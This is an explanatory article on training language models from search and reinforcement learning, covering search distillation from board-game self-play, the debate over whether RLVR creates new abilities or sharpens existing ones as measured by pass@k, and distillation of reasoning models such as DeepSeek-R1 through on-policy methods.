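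A language model can also learn from the search process, including the parts that failed. Suppose the task is to make 30 from the numbers 2, 5 and 8. A record of the search might read "8 × 5 = 40, but 40 and 2 can't make 30, so go back; 8 − 2 = 6, and 6 × 5 = 30." Training on the whole record, rather than only on the answer (8 − 2) × 5, teaches the model to try something, notice a dead end and go back.

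*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two systems that use search to teach language models. Stream of Search (2024) trains a model on search paths flattened into a single text. ASTRO (2025) turns records of Monte Carlo tree search into natural language, including reflection and backtracking.

Both approaches teach the model how to search more than what the search found. The trained model doesn't need an outside program to manage a tree, but a search record that includes every dead end can get very long. The model also learns to produce the wrong steps that precede the right one, so the developer has to decide how many of them it should imitate.

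### How much credit the search deserves

Molfetta and colleagues' own method, Self-Play Search Distillation, keeps only a small part of each search tree. They trained game-playing programs of the MuZero family on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. The programs played against themselves, running 50 simulations per move. From each search, the researchers kept the chosen move, at most one alternative and, if available, one reply. They replayed the moves under the rules, discarded any record that didn't match the replay, and turned the rest into written explanations. A fifth of the training examples were instead simple questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

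In their best method, the student received only the board and wrote its own answer, while a frozen teacher that also received the explanation gave probabilities for each next token. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's instead of having the student copy the explanations. All the training material was about board games, yet Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6.

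That sounds like a remarkable transfer from game search to mathematics, but the study includes a control that changes the picture. The researchers repeated the training with moves from a simple program that follows fixed rules and doesn't search at all. These are the mathematics averages:

| Model | Before training | Copying the search records | Rule-following program | Search distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
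| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The control produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained by Qwen3-4B-Base, or 78%, so at most 2.7 points are due to the search. On the other three models, the difference between search and control is between −0.1 and 0.4 points. The 2.7 points can't be attributed to better moves alone, because the search records also contain alternatives and consequences that the control's shorter explanations lack. A wider range of game rules helped about as much, raising the average from 36.6 to 39.2.

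A program that doesn't search may have improved Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics mostly by teaching it to work through a problem and give a final answer in the required format, since the model had been pretrained but not later trained to answer questions. This would also explain why the models that already had such training gained so little.

The search made more difference in games. On 15 games that the models hadn't trained on, search distillation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate from 15% to 45%, compared with 35% for the control. It also beat the control by 10 and 7 points on the two versions of Qwen3-8B, while Llama won half its games either way. Training on search seems to have taught three of the four models something about choosing moves, but little of it carried over to mathematics.

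### Updating the model during a program search

Searches for better programs and algorithms often don't train the language model they use. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps an archive of programs with their scores, shows some of them to a language model and asks for improvements. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, point out that the model's weights stay frozen. The system improves at a task because its archive fills with better examples, and the model without the archive is no better than before. They suggest this could limit long searches, because strong solutions require increasingly precise improvements from a model that never learns.

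ThetaEvolve removes this limit by applying reinforcement learning after each batch of proposals, so the model learns from the scores of its own attempts while the search is still running. As with AlphaProof's specialists, a developer who only wants the best program can discard the updated weights afterwards. Keeping them makes sense if the model has learned something useful for other problems, but training on one problem may have damaged its other abilities, a risk that searching with frozen weights avoids.

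In SEAL, the framework that Cheong and colleagues used for their experiments, the model reads a passage and writes training material about it. For each piece of material, a separate copy of the model trains on it and then answers questions without seeing the passage, which tests how much the copy has absorbed. SEAL discards the copies' weights but keeps the updates to the main model, which trains on the material that worked best and so gets better at writing it.

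Cheong and co-authors also let the model decide what kind of material to write and some of the training settings. The model's best accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best instructions written by people. Its ideas quickly became similar. Showing it an archive of its best and worst earlier ideas helped for a while, but could also make new ideas converge faster.

AlphaEvolve's developers have suggested, as future work, distilling its gains into later base models. This would move the search's discoveries from a task's archive into weights that every user shares. AlphaEvolve's results come from a frozen model, so they provide no evidence of how much would survive the transfer.

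## Whether reinforcement learning adds knowledge or makes it easier to reach

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model usually solves more problems on its first attempt. It may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or training may only have concentrated its probability on correct answers it already gave some of the time. Researchers often call the second possibility sharpening.

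If reinforcement learning only makes existing knowledge easier to reach, it produces few discoveries, because one could get the same answers by sampling the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) many times and checking the results. A supervisor may then need only elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it already has. If training adds abilities, the weights contain something that sampling the base model would not have revealed.

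Reinforcement learning indisputably adds knowledge to game-playing programs. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so everything it knew about Go came from training. Even a random network can play a brilliant game by chance, but that doesn't mean it already knows how to play. If it picks at random among 250 moves on each of 200 turns, it will produce any particular game about once in $10^{480}$ attempts. The claim that a base model "could already do it" is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. Language models are harder to judge because they start with so much knowledge from human text.

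### The pass@k test

The usual test compares the base model with the trained one at several sampling budgets. The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its expected score on $n$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Take a test with two problems. The base model solves the first on 30% of its attempts and the second on 5%. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 0.2%. The scores are then:

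| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Trained model | 45.1% | 50.4% | 51.6% | 56.0% | 70.1% |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at five. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes such crossings to training that pushes the success rate towards certainty on some problems and lowers it on others. If training only sharpens what the base model can already do, the trained model's lead should shrink or reverse as the number of attempts, $k$, grows, whereas if training adds abilities, the lead should persist at large $k$.

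Lucky guesses are also more likely to succeed when $k$ is large. A model that picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of choosing the right one at least once in 16 attempts. Answers to open-ended questions are harder to guess, but a model will eventually guess the right one if it is a small whole number. Guessing therefore makes the base model look better at the same values of $k$ that provide the evidence for sharpening. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, recommends checking the reasoning in a random sample of the base model's correct solutions and reporting how many were false successes.

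The conclusion also depends on $k$. A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, so "unsolved" only means unsolved in $k$ attempts.

Contaminated benchmarks bias results toward the sharpening view. If the base model saw the test problems and their answers during pretraining, it may recall an answer after many attempts without being able to work it out. Short training runs probably do the same, because training should make existing successes more frequent sooner than it teaches the model anything new.

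### Evidence for sharpening

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* As Qu describes their results, the trained models clearly beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models often caught up when both had enough attempts, and in some comparisons overtook them. Yue and colleagues also checked the reasoning in some of the base models' correct solutions to guard against lucky guesses.

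Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the mixture of pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning amplified patterns the model had already learned from that mixture. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore depended on what pretraining had made available.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at the individual problems that a model gained. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, before and after reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, they found 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but that the trained model got right. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each of the 29:

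| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the base model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

All 29 gained problems were within the base model's reach. However, the test had little chance of finding a new ability, because the base model already solved these problems on 23.5% of its attempts, or about 15 times in 64, but favoured a wrong answer. The sample is also so small that as many as one in ten problems gained in this way could still be out of the base model's reach.

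Some of the measured gains came from learning the answer format rather than from solving problems better. The reward in these experiments required the model to put its final answer inside a particular marker, and a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, often reached the right answer but omitted the marker. After a short run on GSM8K, its accuracy rose by 23 percentage points under strict scoring but by only five under scoring that ignored the format. A fair comparison has to credit the base model with right answers in any format.

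Longer training improved the mathematics itself more. Du and colleagues traced an apparent plateau in accuracy to a schedule that kept shrinking the updates. When they trained for another 2,000 steps with constant-size updates, accuracy scored without regard to format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

They also put a few solved examples in the prompt, which is about the simplest form of elicitation. On GSM8K, this raised the base model from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, the examples raised the base model from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. The examples therefore recovered 97% of the gain from training on GSM8K but only 36% on MATH-500. The rest of the MATH-500 gain could still be sharpening, because a few examples are hardly the best way to draw out an ability.

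### Evidence for new abilities

*ProRL* (2025) addresses the worry about short runs. Du and colleagues cite it for the finding that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

Other researchers control what the model knows before reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models individual functions but withheld their combinations. According to Qu, reinforcement learning could then teach the models the missing combinations, and the models applied what they had learned in new settings.

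Wang and colleagues tested whether models could combine operations they had learned separately, using invented systems of algebra to rule out recall from pretraining. One system adds triples of letters, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and returning to A after Z, so ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which they defined as success on at least one attempt in eight. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%.

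Their explanation is simple arithmetic. If each of five steps succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the whole solution succeeds with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

and if training raises each step to 0.7, the whole solution succeeds with probability

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.168$$

The product of the accuracies on individual steps predicted accuracy on whole problems quite well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models lost little.

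Wang and his co-authors count this as a new capability, but a defender of the sharpening view could also claim the result as support. At a success rate of 0.24%, the base model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about 1,200 attempts would raise that chance to 95%. Training sharpened the individual steps by making familiar ones more dependable, and the model now routinely produces whole solutions that sampling would rarely have found before. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to count steps or whole solutions. The distinction matters little in practice for longer chains, because at 20 steps the base model's chance of success falls to about one in 29 billion.

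*KARL* (2026) reports gains in a very different setting. Databricks, a data and AI company, trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. The company trained one version for three rounds on questions that call for a report based on biomedical papers. Graders score such a report by the share of expected facts it contains, so the researchers replaced pass@k with max@k, the best score among $k$ attempts. After training, one attempt scored as well as the base model's best of eight, and the best of two beat the base model's best of 16.

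That result is hard to explain as a simple shift towards the base model's best answers, at least within 16 attempts. But max@k can rise because every report becomes somewhat more complete, even if the model still can't answer any question that was entirely beyond it before. Sixteen attempts is also too few to show whether the base model would overtake the trained one at 100.

The researchers trained a second version on questions that ask for a single person, place or thing fitting several clues. Of the questions that the base model failed on all 16 attempts, the trained version solved 37.2% at least once but not every time. The researchers had left these questions out of the training data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But chance accounts for some of the improvement. If the base model solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and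 then a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts without any training. Giving the base model another 16 attempts at each question would measure this effect.

Training here seems to have taught the model mostly how to search, rather than the results of searches, since the answers were already in the documents. During long searches the model has to condense its notes to make room for new material, and training made it better at this. When the trained model wrote the summaries for the base model's searches, the base model's accuracy rose from 44% to 54%.

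### How the starting point changes the outcome

Several researchers now think that the studies disagree because their models started from different places. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model, which is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

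Here $p_0$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$ to question $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time ends up right 60% of the time, one that was right 0.01% of the time reaches only 1.5%, and one that was never right stays at zero.

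Li and Liu call the behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget its accessible support. Training is elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent and creation if it adds new ones. Creation usually requires a different source of candidate solutions, such as a search that keeps promising partial answers, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information. Whether a model gains a new ability depends on where the solutions came from, so imitating proofs found by a tree search may add one, and reinforcement learning may not.

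Their position paper contains no experiments, and the formula is incomplete because it treats every question separately, even though all questions share the same weights. Training on related problems may therefore raise the success rate on a problem from zero, as it did in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle world.

Qu turns the idea into predictions by measuring, before training, how often the base model produces a complete correct solution and how well it carries out each component of a solution when given the intermediate state and told the next operation. For the second measurement, Qu uses the worst component's score, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail.

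If the model already produces complete solutions when sampled repeatedly, reinforcement learning should mainly raise pass@1 and change pass@k little at large $k$, as Yue and colleagues found. If the model has all the components of a solution but rarely combines them, training can raise both pass@1 and pass@k, but only if some attempts during training succeed completely and can be rewarded. If a component is missing, reinforcement learning should achieve little until another kind of training supplies it.

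To test this, Qu taught three models with fewer than 2 billion weights to manipulate five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 27451 gives 74512 and then 04512. The test problems combined two to four operations, always including both F and G. Before reinforcement learning, the models had practised F alone or both operations, and some had also seen 100 or 300 examples of combinations. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

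| Earlier training | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| F and G | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

The last row looks like sharpening, because most of the gain is at one attempt. The row above it looks like a new ability, because the trained model solves many problems that the base model missed in 64 attempts. Both rows use the same model and reinforcement-learning procedure, and differ only in the starting point.

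The third row shows that a model with all the parts will not necessarily put them together. Qwen3-1.7B performed F and G perfectly on their own but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because it never produced a successful combination for the reward to reinforce. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed in the same way. Gemma-3-1B, however, went from 0% to an average of 47.6% across three runs. Its logs show that before training it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice prompts at least once in 64 attempts, although it had solved none of the 150 test problems. Those few successes apparently gave the reward enough to reinforce.

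The second row shows that testing a component separately can miss an ability that appears only in context. After training on F and 300 combinations, the model scored zero when asked to perform G by itself, yet it used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu therefore does not claim that measuring components predicts more than counting complete successes. So far, the experiments mainly support the familiar constraint that a model must sample some successes before training can reinforce them.

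What reinforcement learning adds may also depend on the training that came before it. Bansal and colleagues (2026), whose work Qu summarises, applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. This could raise success at large $k$ as well as at one attempt, whereas the conventional order, with imitation first, tended to raise success mainly at one attempt. Results from models already trained by imitation may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can add.

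### What changes inside the model

Comparing outputs doesn't show how the network itself changed. To study its internals, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. For example, one might be active at paragraph breaks and another at arithmetic signs.

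Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Only about ten of its 12,288 features changed substantially, and the change was much larger near the output than in the early layers. The features that grew stronger marked arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. The features that weakened related more to the things and units in the problem and to connecting phrases.

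The researchers then added the strengthened features to the base model's activations without changing its weights. Accuracy under strict scoring rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share of answers with the required marker rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% after training. Adding random directions had no such effect. In this short run, a fixed change to the activations reproduced most of the effect of training, which was mostly on formatting.

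The arithmetic was harder to transfer. Du and his co-authors found a set of features that seemed to take part in calculation. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2% when scoring ignored format, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the calculation features on in the base model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The trained model kept these features active throughout a solution, but in the base model they faded as the text went on. Training had apparently changed how the model sustains a calculation, which can't be reproduced by adding a constant amount of each feature.

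Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation. They trained copies of the same base model on the same data by each method, then fitted a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for several models. Every feature $k$ has a separate set of output weights $w_k$ for each model, which gives a measure of whom it belongs to:

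$$\frac{\lVert w_k^{\text{trained}} \rVert_1}{\lVert w_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert w_k^{\text{trained}} \rVert_1}$$

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means only the trained model uses it. Imitation produced many features above 0.8 and removed some of the base model's own. Reinforcement learning produced few features that belonged to only one model.

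Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone also raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA. These problems can hardly have taught the model everyday facts. The base model had scored no better than guessing, so it was probably failing to use what it already knew, and this part of the improvement looks like elicitation.

Shi and colleagues next looked for features behind such gains. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model across five sets of general questions. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching them off made the trained models get between 14% and 46% of these questions wrong, depending on the model and the question set. Amplifying them in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the wrong answers.

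The second result is weaker than it appears because the researchers tested the base models only on questions those models had answered incorrectly. Any disturbance that changed an answer could therefore raise the score but not lower it. On a question with four options, replacing a wrong answer with one of the other three at random gives the right answer a third of the time, and several of the reported gains are close to that. A comparison with randomly chosen features would show how much these particular features contribute.

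Finding few new features also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. Qu's models could learn to chain F and G using the features they already had for each. The dictionaries are incomplete, so they could miss a new feature. Du and colleagues' autoencoder left slightly more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained. Du and colleagues designed an artificial task to test whether reinforcement learning can create features but report no results from it.

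### Larger and closed models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Qu's largest model had 1.7 billion weights. Du and colleagues saw the same strengthening of formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but their removal experiments gave clear results only at 1.5 billion. Wang and colleagues used models with up to 12 billion weights, trained for 100 steps on artificial problems. *KARL* used a larger model and realistic tasks, but allowed only 16 attempts.

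A larger model could shift the balance between eliciting knowledge and adding it in either direction. It starts with more knowledge to elicit, but it also occasionally solves harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more to build on. The length of training matters too, as the extra 2,000 steps showed, and developers of frontier models can train for far longer than the academic studies did.

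Outsiders generally can't repeat the test on closed frontier models, because pass@k needs both the base model and the trained one, and developers usually offer access only to the trained one. A developer could run the comparison internally, but the hardest problems would take a lot of compute. Showing with 95% confidence that a base model solves a problem less than once in 10,000 attempts requires about 30,000 failures in a row, and a single attempt at a task like *KARL*'s document searches can take 200 steps.

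## Training one model on another model's reasoning

Reinforcement learning on a large language model is expensive, but once it has worked, a developer can pass much of the new ability to other models by training them on what the first model writes. This is distillation, as when the Hex network learned from its search, except that the teacher is a language model that searches by writing a chain of thought.

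### How DeepSeek distilled R1

Partway through training R1, which has 671 billion weights, DeepSeek built a dataset that it also used to train six much smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure:

1. Sample. A checkpoint from the first of the two reinforcement-learning stages wrote several solutions to each problem.
2. Filter. The developers kept only correct solutions, using fixed rules or a language model that compared the answer with a known one. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.
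3. Mix. They combined about 600,000 of these solutions with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. Train. They fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on the data for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning.

R1 itself trained on the same data before its final stage. The students therefore learned from a forerunner of R1, although *DeepSeek-R1* elsewhere describes the samples as R1's own. Nearly half the examples are mathematics, and these average about 6,100 tokens. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 142,000 for training R1-Zero and R1.

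The table compares the four Qwen students with R1 and with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. Scores in the second column are for the most common of 64 answers. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. All scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME, 64 votes | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
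| 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight base model, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. The result was well behind the distilled model on every test:

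| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

A likely reason is that the teacher's text contains solutions that the student would rarely or never have sampled. The comparison leaves out the resources used to train the teacher, so it is only useful to developers who already have a good one. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

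Direct reinforcement learning did even worse on smaller models. In early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion weights made no meaningful progress on AIME and became repetitive as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% with reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. The distilled 7-billion-weight model scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

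Distillation can also work with very little data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the same 32-billion-weight base model on R1's solutions to 920 old AIME problems, and found that this could beat reinforcement learning that used far more data and computation. So few solutions are unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics.

Small distilled models have since improved a lot. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that an 8-billion-weight student of R1's May 2025 update scores 86% on AIME 2024. That is higher than the original R1's score, but part of the gain comes from a newer base model, and the problems have been public since early 2024, so some may have been in the training data. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds distillation throughout the training of this year's leading models, often with a teacher no larger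 than the student.

### Three training signals

The simplest signal is the teacher's text. Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's. The teacher writes a solution $y$ to problem $x$, and training reduces

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim q$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. DeepSeek used this loss for R1's students. It needs nothing except the text, so it works when the two models divide text into different tokens, or when the teacher is available only through a paid service.

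A developer with access to the teacher's internals can also match its probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad y \sim q$$

The inner sum is the forward KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. If the teacher would write "so" 60% of the time and "hence" 40%, each sampled text contains only one of them, but the probabilities include both. Both losses train the student towards the same target on average, but the loss that uses the probabilities is less noisy. It normally requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

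In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it:

$$L_{\text{on}} = \sum_t \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad y \sim p$$

The inner sum is now the reverse KL divergence. Thinking Machines Lab estimates it from the sampled token alone, as $\log p(y_t) - \log q(y_t)$. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. Every token gets a score, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer. The teacher can score a finished text in a single forward pass.

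The direction of the divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher has two good ways to begin a solution and almost never uses a third, bad one:

| | Good opening 1 | Good opening 2 | Bad opening | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Student A | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student B | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

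Student A scores better under forward KL, which heavily penalises a student for neglecting anything the teacher often does. Student B scores better under reverse KL because it rarely starts badly, even though it has given up one good opening.

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows both effects. For a student trained on short stretches of its own text, switching from forward to reverse KL raised average accuracy on MATH-500 from 34.3% to 42.7%. But the student's answers became less varied, its pass@k was no better and sometimes worse, and training on long texts became unstable. Forward KL was the safer starting point for later reinforcement learning, which needs variety to explore.

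On-policy distillation also depends on the student already writing something the teacher would consider plausible. If the student never uses a necessary fact or technique, the teacher's scores on its text can't easily introduce it. Developers therefore usually train on teacher text first. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results for Qwen3-8B that start from such a model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | GPU hours |
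|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher text or probabilities | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on 400,000 teacher solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% by training on more teacher text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but that estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 problems to two million. As with R1, none of these figures include the compute used to train the teacher.

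### Mistakes that the teacher never makes

Suppose a student model is multiplying 17 by 24. Its teacher always writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 408. The student has learned this layout but mistakenly writes 17 × 4 = 58. That line never appears in the teacher's solutions, so the student hasn't been trained to continue from it. It will probably add 340 and 58 as the layout requires and answer 398.

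In on-policy distillation, the teacher computes next-word probabilities along the student's own line. It gives the incorrect "58" a very low probability and may then give a high probability to a word that begins a correction, so the student learns both to avoid the error and to recover from it. DAGGER did the same for the Hex network by labelling positions from the network's own games.

The problem grows with the length of the solution. If one in a thousand of a student's tokens is something its teacher would not write, only about one in 400 of its 6,000-token solutions will contain no such token. Using a reasoning model as the teacher helps somewhat, because its text includes corrections of its own mistakes, but the student may make different mistakes.

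Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example in which a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher mostly penalized the words that began each mistaken line of reasoning. The final answer was wrong but got no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it and on-policy distillation scores the steps without checking the result.

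The teacher's scores are useful only if it can interpret the student's text. Fu, Huang and colleagues stress that the signal has to stay informative on text the student generates, and a strong teacher may have had little training in continuing from a weaker model's confused reasoning.

### Merging specialists

In 2026, many developers use on-policy distillation to combine several models into one. They train a separate copy of a model for each field, such as mathematics, programming or tool use, usually with reinforcement learning. These specialists then teach a single student. Training one model on each field in turn tends to damage what it learned earlier. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), whose model combines five specialists, describes a similar "see-saw effect" when developers average the specialists' weights.

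For each problem, the student writes an answer and the specialist teacher in that field scores it. The specialists generally start from the same base model, and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) explains that their shared vocabulary makes token-by-token scoring possible. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than ten teachers for a large general model, while *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) reports four for a model small enough to run on a phone.

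Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. *DeepSeek-V4* computes the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, because estimates from the sampled token alone are noisy and often make training unstable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does the same to merge a specialist in tool use with one in safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026), with seven specialists, could use the full distribution but uses only the sampled token. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that using only the sampled token may do more harm when there are many teachers and long answers, although the full distribution takes more compute.

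*Motif 3* also switches off the verifier during merging. The student then imitates a specialist's answers whether they are right or wrong, so earlier training needs to have made the specialist reliable.

These reports mostly describe what the developers did, without comparing the alternatives. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, compared them using six specialists that had moved unusually far from their common starting point:

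| Method | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student before merging | 70.10 | 0% |
| Training on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Averaging the weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Matching probabilities on the specialists' text | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best earlier on-policy method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
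| Specialists, each in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

Having the student write the training text made surprisingly little difference by itself. Larger gains came with changes to the starting point and the training problems. Liang and colleagues first average the weights of the student and all the specialists, so the student starts closer to its teachers. In general reasoning, this raised the overlap between the student's 32 most likely tokens and the specialist's from 68.8% to 75.3%. They then train on problems that the specialist solves and the student doesn't, and give every specialist equal weight regardless of answer length.

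The percentages make the differences look bigger than they are, because the specialists were only 3.57 points ahead of the student. Five of the six fields also use private tests, four of them exclusively. In an open comparison using a 4-billion-weight model, whose specialists also began with a low overlap with the student, the new method's advantage was much smaller: it recovered 97.5% of the gain, while the best earlier method from the table recovered 94.1%.

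### A teacher that sees more than the student

A model can also teach itself if one copy of it has extra information. Let $e$ be a hint, a worked solution or a record of a search. The student writes an answer to $x$ without seeing $e$, and a copy with frozen weights $\bar\theta$ supplies the target

$$q(v) = p_{\bar\theta}(v \mid x, e, y_{<t})$$

Training moves the student's probabilities towards $q$, so that the student behaves as if it had seen $e$. Hugging Face reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer 2.5 model this way, using a written hint about the desired behaviour as $e$. The method can compile a search result directly, since $e$ can be whatever the search found.

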